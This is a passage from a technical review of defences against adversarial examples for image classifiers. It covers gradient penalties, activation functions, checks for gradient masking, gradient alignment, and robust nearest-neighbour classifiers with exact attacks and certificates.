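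FGSM training needs less computation than three-step PGD training, and slightly less per batch than the penalty. On Swin-B, FGSM training with random starts was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalty under ten-step PGD at epoch 43, but then it collapsed. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52 per cent under FGSM and 9.78 per cent under 100-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no such collapse on ImageNet at this budget, so the long training schedule may be responsible. The penalty stayed stable for all 100 epochs, which is an advantage over plain FGSM training. GradAlign and its successors that need less computation also prevent the collapse, so comparing the penalty with one of them would be a harder test.

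The penalty also came close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet and a budget of 8/255. It reached 39.60 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05 for three-step adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was higher (77.74 per cent against 69.81). However, this baseline is weak. In the 2026 benchmark described in the previous section, multi-step adversarial training and the best fast methods reached about 50 per cent under AutoAttack at the same budget. The ImageNet result is much better evidence for the penalty, because its baseline was close to the best published network of its size.

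### Why the gap widens

The penalty acts only at the unaltered image, so the loss might be flat there but steep nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured whether this happens on ImageNet validation images.

The two robust networks had almost the same gradient size and curvature at the images themselves. The average ℓ2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The largest curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. So penalising the gradient alone also removed nearly all the curvature at the image, which CURE had needed a separate term to do.

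The networks differed away from the image. Along the path of a five-step PGD attack, the penalised network's curvature rose faster than the adversarially trained network's, and its gradient norm and loss then rose faster too. The local linearity error, which measures how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within the budget, was about twice as large for the penalised network. This fits the accuracies in the table, where the gap between the two networks grows roughly three or four times each time the budget doubles. An error from neglected curvature should grow about four times.

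When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to images with Gaussian noise, robust accuracy rose slightly, from 51.66 to 52.04 per cent. When they applied it to attacked images, starting from the adversarially trained network, one epoch of training gave 56.49 per cent, a little more than adversarial training alone. But this version needs an attack at every step, so it no longer saves computation.

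A theoretical result explains why the two methods should agree at small budgets. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained with an objective closely related to adversarial training, in the limit where the training set and the network grow infinitely large and the budget shrinks to zero. In that limit, the best solution to the training problem is a classifier that, among the most accurate possible, minimises the sum of the average dual norm of the input gradient (the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks) and a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent will find this solution or how small the budget must be.

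An ℓ1 penalty tends to push many entries to exactly zero, so Lunk and colleagues use their theorem to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse gradients, in which most pixels contribute almost nothing. But on Swin-B, the adversarially trained network had sparser gradients than the network trained directly on the ℓ1 penalty. Almost all the difference was in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on that channel, but clean and robust accuracy both fell slightly, and they could not establish the cause.

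On clean images that it misclassifies, the adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient, while the penalised network often has a small one. Flattening the loss around a misclassified image does not improve robust accuracy, so part of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

### ReLU, GeLU and SiLU

To find out why their penalty worked when earlier ones had not, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50 already trained with ReLU. They replaced every ReLU with a smooth function, either GeLU or SiLU, which both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they trained each altered network normally for three epochs to recover it, and trained the ReLU network for three more epochs too. They then trained copies of all three networks for 50 epochs, with either the penalty or adversarial training.

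| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one point with adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy also fell to 17 per cent, so the penalty both failed to protect the network and kept it from learning the task well.

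A network with one hidden layer shows what goes wrong. Its score and input gradient are

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and ∇ₓf = Σ aᵢ · φ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) · wᵢ

where φ is the activation function and φ′ its slope. With ReLU, each slope is either 0 or 1, so the gradient is a sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are switched on. A small change to bᵢ leaves this sum exactly as it was, unless it switches the unit on or off, and then the sum jumps. Suppose that a unit's input falls from 0.01 to −0.01. A ReLU's slope drops from 1 to 0, while a GeLU's slope moves only from 0.508 to 0.492.

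Double backpropagation needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. For a ReLU network, this derivative contains no information about which units are about to switch. Training can still shrink aᵢ and wᵢ, but that also weakens the signals the network uses to classify. It can't gradually move a unit away from its corner, because the move doesn't reduce the penalty until the unit has crossed the corner. The penalty still varies smoothly with the weights through the predicted probabilities, which also affect the loss gradient. But a step that should reduce the gradient, based on its derivatives, may increase it when several units switch at once.

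The experiment is convincing about this penalty at this strength, but ReLU networks may still benefit from weaker penalties. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks gained robustness on ImageNet at 2/255 and kept most of their clean accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the optimiser mattered too. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 3,892 in an ordinary Swin-B and 37 in an adversarially trained one, so the penalty has to shrink the norm about a hundredfold, and the penalty's value changes drastically early in training. With a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, accuracy crashed even on smooth networks. They used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a sudden large gradient does not produce an equally large step. They also started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and gradually increased the weight of the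 penalty over the first five epochs. They suggest that the lack of such precautions may be another reason earlier results were inconclusive.

### How far the smoothness explanation goes

If smooth activations helped robustness in general, the smoothest ones should do best in adversarial training too. Yu and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026. They used families of activation functions with an adjustable corner. The simplest is

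φ(z) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αz))

which gets closer to ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative is largest at z = 0, where it equals α/4. This number measures how sharply the function bends.

Robust accuracy did not rise steadily with smoothness. It peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side, for two sizes of network, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

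| Activation | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% |
| GeLU | 0.80 | 51.69% |
| Swish | 0.50 | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.00 | 43.11% |
| Best adjustable function | 7.00 | 54.79% |

GeLU is 0.3 points better than ReLU, but Yu and colleagues ran each of their adjustable settings once, so differences this small mean little. Swish, also called SiLU, comes three points below ReLU here, although it was the best of three functions in the ImageNet experiment with adversarial training. The best function in this experiment bends almost nine times as sharply as GeLU.

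These results count against a general rule that smoother is better, but they do not test the explanation for the gradient penalty. Adversarial training never differentiates the input gradient, so a jump in the activation's slope poses no particular problem. Yu and colleagues explain their results by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. Training penalised networks with the same adjustable functions would test whether the jump in slope is the problem with ReLU. If it is, the penalty should work over a range of values of α and then fail as the corner becomes too sharp. The best values of α might also give a function sharper than GeLU, in which case the Swin-B result could still improve.

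Other evidence on activation functions is more limited. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compares eleven functions under adversarial training and ranks ReLU best, but uses only FGSM as the attack. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tests networks that rate image quality and finds that smoother activations are not a strong defence by themselves but sometimes help training-based defences. This is consistent with the ResNet-50 results.

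### Checks for gradient masking

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked through the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. These are the penalised Swin-B's accuracies under different attacks at 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 54% |
| PGD, built against the adversarially trained network | 63.59% |
| PGD, following the ℓ2 direction | 65% |

Examples transferred from another network worked much worse than direct attacks, whereas they might have worked better if the network's gradients were misleading. The choice of source network matters because, according to earlier findings cited in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarial examples transfer more readily between networks whose loss gradients point in similar directions. The two robust Swin networks have visibly similar gradients, so the adversarially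 trained one was a sensible source. A second penalised network might be a better source, since Ross and Doshi-Velez found that examples built against a penalised network fooled all their other networks.

The attacks had also converged. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. A larger version of AutoAttack, with an extra loss function and an untargeted boundary attack, raised it by 0.08 points and took over five times as long. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, as it should when an attacker can change the image freely.

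AutoAttack isn't an adaptive attack, because none of its component attacks were designed for this defence, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues discuss it under that heading. They reason that the penalty shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy, while AutoAttack includes attacks that use other losses and one that uses no gradients. This does cover the most obvious way the defence could make an attack fail without making the model robust.

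A tailored attack could exploit the curvature just outside the image by starting many runs from points where the gradient has already grown, as Lee and Chandrakasan did for other defences, or by building its examples on a second penalised network. I expect such an attack to lower the measured robustness by a few points at most, because PGD, AutoAttack and the transfer test give similar results. The 2.4-point gap between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack here is close to the three points by which ten-step PGD overstated the robustness of a public adversarially trained Swin-B relative to AutoAttack.

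The group that proposed the defence ran all of these tests. It released its code and models, but no independent replication on ImageNet seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### Gradients that follow edges

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in where their gradients are large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each network's gradients with the strength of the edges in the image, which they measured at each pixel by adding the squares of the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B, so its gradients tended to be larger in flat regions. It was +0.56 for both robust networks, so their gradients tended to be larger at edges.

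To find out whether this pattern causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained a Swin-B to have gradients that follow edges, without penalising the size of the gradients. For each image they picked a class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned a high probability, and took the gradient of that class's score. They rewarded a high cosine similarity between this gradient and the edge map. Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking the gradient did not directly increase the reward.

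The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 76.80 per cent and a robust accuracy of 35.02 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255. The robust accuracy was about 62 per cent of what adversarial training achieved, while the ordinary network's was zero. Training took 128 epochs instead of 100.

Two variants failed. The first tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, but the cosine similarity was still zero after 27 epochs. The second aligned only the absolute size of the class gradient at each pixel. Training succeeded and the gradients followed the edges, but the network was not robust, and its gradients changed sign from one pixel to the next.

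The second failure means that large gradients on edges are not enough. Their signs matter too, and the successful version controlled them. An edge map has no negative entries, so if a class gradient matched it perfectly, the FGSM step would brighten or darken the whole picture evenly, which rarely changes a network's prediction. The edge map is also the same for every class. If the gradients of all the class scores matched it and had similar lengths, any small change to the image would raise or lower all the scores by similar amounts and leave the label unchanged. Edge alignment could therefore make the network less sensitive in much the same way as a gradient penalty, without explicitly penalising gradient size. The gradients of real networks match the edges only partly, and measuring the gradients of the differences between class scores would show how much of the robustness comes from this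 effect.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. They hope it will lead to networks that respond to edges by design and are robust after ordinary training. However, the failed variant's gradients also resembled the edges, which suggests a narrower reading.

### Aligning gradients with images of each class

The edge experiment built on the older observation that changing an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for "horse" makes the image begin to look like a horse, whereas with an ordinary network it just becomes grainy. Researchers call the first kind of gradient perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found such gradients under randomised smoothing, so they are not unique to adversarial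 training.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, were the first to train for the property directly. For each image and each class, they chose a target direction and penalised the network if the gradient of that class's score pointed elsewhere. The simplest targets pointed from the image towards another, such as the average image of the class. The best came from a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. The difference between how the model removes noise with the label "horse" and without a label gives the changes that would make the image more horse-like.

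On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the diffusion targets gave 23.97 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 37.59 per cent for adversarial training. The simple targets gave between 7.5 and 13.5 per cent. The method did better under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, with 55.39 per cent compared with 60.82 per cent for a network adversarially trained for that norm. Ganz and colleagues suggest that this is because cosine similarity is based on ordinary straight-line geometry. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was only 5.50 per cent.

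Alignment was more useful where adversarial training works poorly. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it reached 43.53 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30 for adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 43.54 to 45.78 per cent and clean accuracy by 1.55 points. Networks also became more robust as the weight on alignment increased, which is good evidence that the alignment term caused the improvement.

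Nobody has compared the two kinds of target on the same network. Edge alignment has the far higher figure, 35 per cent on full ImageNet against 5.5 per cent for the other target on Tiny-ImageNet, but the budgets and networks were different, and Swin-B had the advantage of ordinary pretraining on ImageNet.

### DeepDefense

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns the loss gradient with the input image, and does the same with the internal activations of the first few layers. If the gradient is parallel to the image x, changes perpendicular to x have no first-order effect on the loss. Changes along x only scale the image, which Lin and colleagues regard as harmless.

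However, an attacker does not have to stay perpendicular to x. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step still raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, whichever way the gradient points, so alignment limits the increase only if it also makes the gradient small. Alignment also carried over poorly to new images. In the network aligned at three layers, the average cosine at those layers was about 0.94 on training images but only 0.52 to 0.54 on test images.

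Lin and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 images that every network classified correctly. APGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
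| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| "AutoAttack" | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

The last row can't be right. AutoAttack includes APGD, which alone fooled the undefended network on almost every image, so a correct run with the same budget would have reduced that network's accuracy to near zero.

Targeted APGD was the strongest attack on DeepDefense, reducing its accuracy to 19.35 per cent. The adversarially trained network's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was slightly higher, at 21.63 per cent under a many-step variant of FGSM. DeepDefense's fall from 74.57 per cent under PGD to 19.35 under targeted APGD is a strong sign of gradient masking. By comparison, the penalised Swin-B lost only 2.4 points between PGD and AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues' edge-based baseline fell similarly, from 62.44 per cent under PGD to 15.42 under targeted APGD, so a gradient that follows edges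 does not guarantee robustness either.

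## Nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw inputs

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained weights, so it cannot be trained with a gradient penalty. Its robustness depends on where the stored examples lie and how the classifier measures distance, which makes it easier to analyse than a neural network. With one neighbour, the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification can be computed exactly. Most of the encouraging results, however, come from data with few features.

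### The distance to another class's region

With k = 1, the classifier gives the same class to every input in the region closer to one stored example than to any other. The size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification is the distance from the input to the nearest region assigned to another class.

Suppose the classifier stores one example of the right class at (0, 0) and one of another class at (4, 0), and the input is (1, 0). The border between the two regions is the vertical line halfway between the examples, so the attacker must move the input by at least 1 to reach it. The certificate from the first section is half the difference between the input's distances to the nearest other-class example and the nearest own-class example, which is also (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

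The certificate is often smaller than the true distance. If the input is (1, 3) instead, it is still 1 away from the border, but its distances to the two examples are 3.16 and 4.24, and half the gap is only 0.54. If a and b are the distances from the input to the two examples, and D is the distance between the examples, the exact distance to the border is

(b² − a²)/(2D) = (b − a)/2 · (a + b)/D

The first factor is the certificate, and the second is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. When a, b and D are all about equal, as often happens in data with many features, the true distance is nearly twice the certificate.

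A larger training set allows a stronger certificate. To get the label of an other-class example q, the attacker must bring the input closer to q than to every example of the right class. The change must therefore be at least as long as the distance from the input to the furthest border between q and a right-class example. The smallest of these distances over all q is a proven safe distance, and computing it requires only the formula above.

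### Certificates for several neighbours

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) proves a similar certificate for larger k. If the input moves by less than half the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th distances, the k nearest examples stay the same, and so does the vote. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) proves that the safe distance falls to a quarter of the gap if an attacker or measurement error can move the stored examples as well as the input, and that no larger fraction is safe in general.

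The vote can stay the same even when the neighbours change, so the defender doesn't need to keep the same neighbours. For example, suppose k = 3 and there are two classes, with own-class examples at distances 2, 3 and 4 and other-class examples at 3.5 and 7. The third and fourth nearest examples are at 3.5 and 4, so Touza's certificate is only 0.25. But the vote changes only if the second-nearest other-class example, at distance 7, becomes closer than the second-nearest own-class example, at distance 3. Each distance can change by at most the size of the attacker's perturbation, so no perturbation smaller than (7 − 3)/2 = 2 can change the vote.

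### Small k and mixed labels

More training data does not necessarily make these distances larger. Wang and colleagues studied what happens as the number of training examples n grows without limit, for two classes and Euclidean distance. They measured "astuteness", or true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way within a given radius.

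Their first result concerns inputs whose label is uncertain, meaning that both labels occur among near-identical inputs. If k stays fixed as the training set grows, the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer at such an input shrinks to zero. With enough data, even a tiny ball around the input contains many separate groups of k examples. By chance, one group will be labelled all 1s and another all 0s, so an attacker can get either answer by moving the input very slightly.

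A nearest-neighbour classifier with small k is robust only well inside regions where every example has the same label. If 10 per cent of the labels near an input are 0s and k is 5, a group of five has a majority of 0s with probability 0.86 per cent, so among 350 separate groups there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one such majority. Ordinary accuracy suffers much less. If every input has this 10 per cent chance of the rarer label, a one-neighbour classifier is right 82 per cent of the time in the limit of infinite training data, but it has no robustness at any positive radius.

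Larger groups are less likely to have misleading majorities. Wang and colleagues prove that if k grows at least as fast as

√(d · n · log n)

where d is the number of features, kNN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every input its more probable label. At that size, every ball containing k examples has an average label close to the expected one. The classifier then agrees with the Bayes-optimal one not only at the input but at all the points around it that an attacker could reach. For accuracy alone, k can grow much more slowly. Wang and colleagues left open whether robustness really requires the faster rate.

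This k is too large to be practical for images. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 174 for 2,000 examples with two features. For 2,000 MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, it gives about 3,450, which is more neighbours than there are images.

### Removing uncertain examples

Wang and colleagues therefore returned to k = 1 and changed the training set. Their method, Robust 1-NN, works as follows:

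1. For each training example, average the labels of a fairly large number of its neighbours. If the average is too close to one half, mark the example as uncertain; otherwise give it the majority label.
2. Keep every example whose own label matches this majority label, provided that all training examples within distance r have the same majority label.
3. From the remaining examples, add back as many as possible without leaving two differently labelled examples within r of each other.
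4. Run an ordinary one-neighbour classifier on the examples that are left.

With their settings and 2,000 training examples, the first step uses 157 neighbours and requires more than 95 per cent of them to agree. This large vote happens once, during training, and is used only to choose which examples to keep. Given enough data, the method is robust to perturbations of almost distance r in dense regions where the Bayes-optimal classifier is also robust.

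They tested it on three two-class problems. The first, Halfmoon, is an artificial set of two interlocking crescents in the plane, with 2,000 training points. The second was to tell 1s from 7s in 2,000 MNIST images. The third was to predict whether an abalone was older than 10.5 years from seven physical measurements, with 500 training examples. One white-box attack moved the input straight towards the nearest example of the other class, and another ran FGSM on a smoothed version of the classifier.

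Robust 1-NN was more accurate than ordinary 1-NN and adversarially trained 1-NN at every attack size on Halfmoon and Abalone. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Black-box attacks through substitute models reduced accuracy less than the white-box attacks. However, a later exact attack showed that all of these attacks missed the nearest adversarial example by a wide margin.

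### An exact attack

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues developed the exact attack in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. For k = 1, it takes each stored example q of another class and finds the point x′ in q's region that is closest to the input x:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to ‖x′ − q‖₂ ≤ ‖x′ − p‖₂ for every other stored example p

Squaring both sides of a constraint makes the terms in ‖x′‖² cancel, which leaves

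2(p − q)·x′ ≤ ‖p‖₂² − ‖q‖₂²

This is linear in x′. In the example above, it reduces to requiring the first coordinate to be at least 2. If the attacker's budget uses the ℓ2 norm, each search is a quadratic program, a standard problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. With an ℓ∞ budget, it is a linear program, which is easier to solve. The attack solves one program for each example from another class and keeps the shortest change. Because these programs cover every region where the label differs, the result also certifies that no smaller change can alter the label.

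For larger k, each region belongs to a set of k examples, so the number of possible regions grows rapidly. With 2,000 stored examples, there are 2,000 regions for k = 1, up to 1.3 billion for k = 3, and up to 265 trillion for k = 5. Yang and colleagues therefore used an approximation for k = 3 that searches only the regions containing the 50 nearest examples with a different label. Every adversarial example it finds is real, but it may miss a closer one, so it gives no certificate.

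They ran the attacks on nine two-class datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1. For images, they first reduced the pixels to 25 features with principal component analysis. These are some of the average ℓ∞ distances to the adversarial examples that each attack found against an undefended one-neighbour classifier. A shorter distance means a better attack.

| Dataset | Towards other class | Smoothed classifier | Black-box | Exact |
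|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.161 | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.070 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.140 | 0.029 |

On the MNIST digits, the attack through a smoothed classifier made the model look almost four times as robust as it was, and the attack that moved straight towards the other class made it look more than twice as robust. The heuristics did best on Halfmoon, which has only two features. Wang and colleagues relied on versions of these two attacks, so their robust accuracies were probably too high for all the methods they compared, especially on MNIST.

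Where both attacks could run, the approximate one gave a distance of 0.073 on MNIST, close to the exact attack's 0.070. This is some reason to trust it for k = 3, where it gave 0.097 on the same digits and the next-best attack gave 0.221. Three neighbours seem somewhat more robust than one, but nobody knows how far 0.097 is from the true distance.

### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues also proposed a simpler way to choose which training examples to delete. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes the fewest needed to leave every pair with different labels at least 2r apart.

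To choose which examples to delete, the method draws a graph with a line between each pair of examples that is too close, then deletes the smallest set of examples that touches every line. If one 7 is too close to three 1s, deleting the 7 removes three lines. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this problem exactly and quickly. With three or more, finding the smallest set is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in every case), but a simple greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

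The half-gap certificate can be used to work out how much robustness pruning guarantees. Suppose pruning and classification use the same distance, and the nearest remaining example of the right class is at distance a from the input. Every example of another class is then at least 2r − a away, so no change shorter than r − a can alter the label. The guaranteed radius is almost r when the input is very close to such a right-class example, and it falls to zero as a reaches r, beyond which there is no guarantee.

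These results are for a one-neighbour classifier pruned with r = 0.3. Accuracy is measured on 200 test inputs, and distance is averaged over 100 correctly classified ones using the exact ℓ∞ attack.

| Dataset | Examples kept | Clean accuracy, before and after | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |
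| Halfmoon | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0%, 84.0% | 0.058, 0.161 |
| Fourclass | 453 of 662 | 100%, 75.0% | 0.090, 0.278 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5%, 96.5% | 0.070, 0.097 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |

Pruning increased the distance on all nine datasets, though by widely varying amounts. Because the attack is exact, the gains can't come from gradient masking or a poor search. On Diabetes, the distance rose almost fivefold while accuracy fell by 3.5 points. On Fourclass, an artificial dataset with two features, accuracy fell by a quarter. On the MNIST digits, pruning reduced accuracy only slightly but added less than 40 per cent to the distance, which stayed far below the 0.3 used for pruning. New images probably lie too far from the stored ones to benefit much, and the classifier also used Euclidean distance while the pruning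 used ℓ∞.

A larger r can make the classifier no better than guessing. At r = 0.5, differently labelled examples must be 1 apart, which is the entire range of a feature. For T-shirts and shirts, this requirement left 6,000 of the 12,000 examples and an accuracy of 49.5 per cent.

Adversarial pruning did at least as well as Robust 1-NN on all nine datasets, tying on four. Adversarial training made the one-neighbour classifier less robust on eight of the nine. A likely reason is that the classifier then stores altered copies of the training examples, some of which end up closer to inputs of the other class.

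### When more data helps

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, asked which classifiers reach the best possible robust accuracy as the training set size n grows. If the classes are more than 2r apart, nearest neighbours reach it for any k such that k/n tends to zero as n grows, including k = 1. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because labels aren't mixed when the classes are separated.

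Some classifiers are not robust even when the classes are well separated. A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells, splits crowded cells further, and takes a vote in each. If the positive examples lie between 0 and 0.25 on a line and the negative ones between 0.5 and 1, the cell from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty and gets a default label, here negative. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into that cell, which limits robust accuracy to 80 per cent if the classes are equally common. A one-neighbour classifier puts the border near 0.375, too far from either class for the attacker to push an input across it.

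When classes overlap, the Bayes-optimal classifier can be a poor goal for a defence. If the more probable label alternates over distances shorter than r, an attacker can change the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer at every input, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answer. Yang and colleagues therefore defined the "r-optimal" classifier as the one with the highest robust accuracy at radius r. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that adversarial pruning followed by nearest neighbours approaches the r-optimal classifier as the training set grows. Robust 1-NN instead aims to be robust at the inputs where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust.

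They checked the theory on Halfmoon with an exact ℓ∞ attack. On noiseless data, at a radius of 0.1, the robust accuracy of the one-neighbour classifier approached 100 per cent as the training set grew, while that of the histogram approached 50 per cent. On noisy data, with pruning and a radius of 0.09, the accuracies were about 80 and 70 per cent respectively.

### How fast robustness can improve

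These theorems apply in the limit of unlimited data and don't show how much data a given level of robustness requires. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give the rates for ℓ2 attacks of radius r. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the Bayes-optimal classifier's error without an attack. To within a factor of two, the difference is the classifier's ordinary excess error plus the share of inputs within r of its decision boundary.

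The best achievable rate depends on how smoothly the label probabilities change across the input space and on how many inputs are close to a coin toss. In one fairly typical case (smoothness 1 in every direction and a margin exponent of ½, in their notation), the excess error in the worst case is of order

n^(−3/(2d + 4)) + r^(3/4)

The first term falls with more data, but very slowly when there are many features. Halving it takes 4 times as many examples with one feature and about 260,000 times as many with 25. The second term does not depend on n, so it remains even if the defender knows the data distribution exactly. It depends on the direction in which the label probabilities change least smoothly, so smoothness in other directions does not reduce it.

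The theory also explains why robust classifiers have to average over wider areas. Smaller cells follow the data more closely but create more borders, and inputs near a border are vulnerable to attack. In the case above, cells should be at least about √r wide, so an attack radius of 0.01 requires cells at least about 0.1 wide. Wang and colleagues' large k serves a similar purpose.

Wider cells can reduce clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some attack sizes, no classifier can achieve the best rate both with and without an attack, though the conflict can be mild. In their one-feature example, with r shrinking as 1/√n, requiring the best clean rate multiplies the excess error under attack by about n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million examples.

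Their own classifier fits a polynomial in each cell and chooses the cell sizes that give the lowest error under attack on held-out data. They compared it with earlier methods on 569 breast-cancer cases, each with three measurements scaled to between 0 and 1. These are the average error rates over attack radii from 0 to 0.08.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 6.35% |
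| Neural network, adversarial training with PGD | 6.79% |
| Neural network, TRADES | 7.01% |
| Adversarial pruning and kNN | 8.92% |
| Robust 1-NN | 9.61% |

Both nearest-neighbour defences had higher error than the adversarially trained networks at every radius, even though nearest neighbours should do well with three features and hundreds of examples. The defences' guarantees apply in the limit of large samples and evidently do not ensure good results on a dataset this small.

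### Learned distances

All of these methods take the distance function as given. Touza tried to learn a better one that weights each feature according to where the input lies. A genetic algorithm chooses the weights, and its objective rewards a wide gap between the nearest same-class and other-class examples.

The half-gap certificate still applies, but the safe radius is now half the gap divided by κ, the most the learned distance can change when the input moves by a length of 1. In the first example, making the horizontal axis count ten times as much raises the two distances from 1 and 3 to 10 and 30. But κ is then 10, so the safe radius is still 1. A learned distance therefore helps only if it increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases κ.

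In Touza's experiments on 13 datasets, no distance function was significantly more accurate than the others overall. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the standardised test inputs, the learned local distance lost 5.8 points of accuracy, compared with 3.8 for Euclidean distance. Touza attributes this to training, which favoured distances dominated by the single closest example, so that the method usually selected k = 1, while the median k with Euclidean distance was 6. Noise is a much weaker test than an attack, so this result is discouraging for the idea that a learned distance will make a classifier robust by itself.

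### What pixel distance measures

A certificate for a nearest-neighbour classifier is only useful if the classifier is accurate and nearby inputs mean the same thing. Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning in images. If a white vertical stroke on a black background, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, is shifted sideways by 2 pixels, it no longer overlaps the original. 80 pixels therefore change between 0 and 1, and the ℓ2 distance is √80, or about 8.9. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3, so the original image is closer to a blank one than to the shifted copy.

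Nearest-neighbour classification works on MNIST because the images are small and centred and there are many examples, so some stored image usually has a similar stroke in a similar place. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MNIST digits begin to look like digits of the target class when an attack built on nearest neighbours alters them. This suggests that pixel distance corresponds fairly well to meaning on this dataset.

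The same work reports that nearest neighbours kept 78 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 0.5 that reduced a robust network's accuracy to zero. The attack relied on gradients, so it tested nearest neighbours only on examples transferred from another model. Their true robust accuracy at that budget must be far lower, because a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, which is correct for only one of the ten digits.

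Nearest-neighbour classifiers make many errors on slightly harder images even without an attack. In Touza's tests on 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images, reduced to 40 features, Euclidean distance gave 80.2 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of clothing, and the best learned distance gave 80.8. Yang and colleagues' one-neighbour classifier also reached only 80 per cent, even though it had 12,000 training images and only two classes, T-shirts and shirts.

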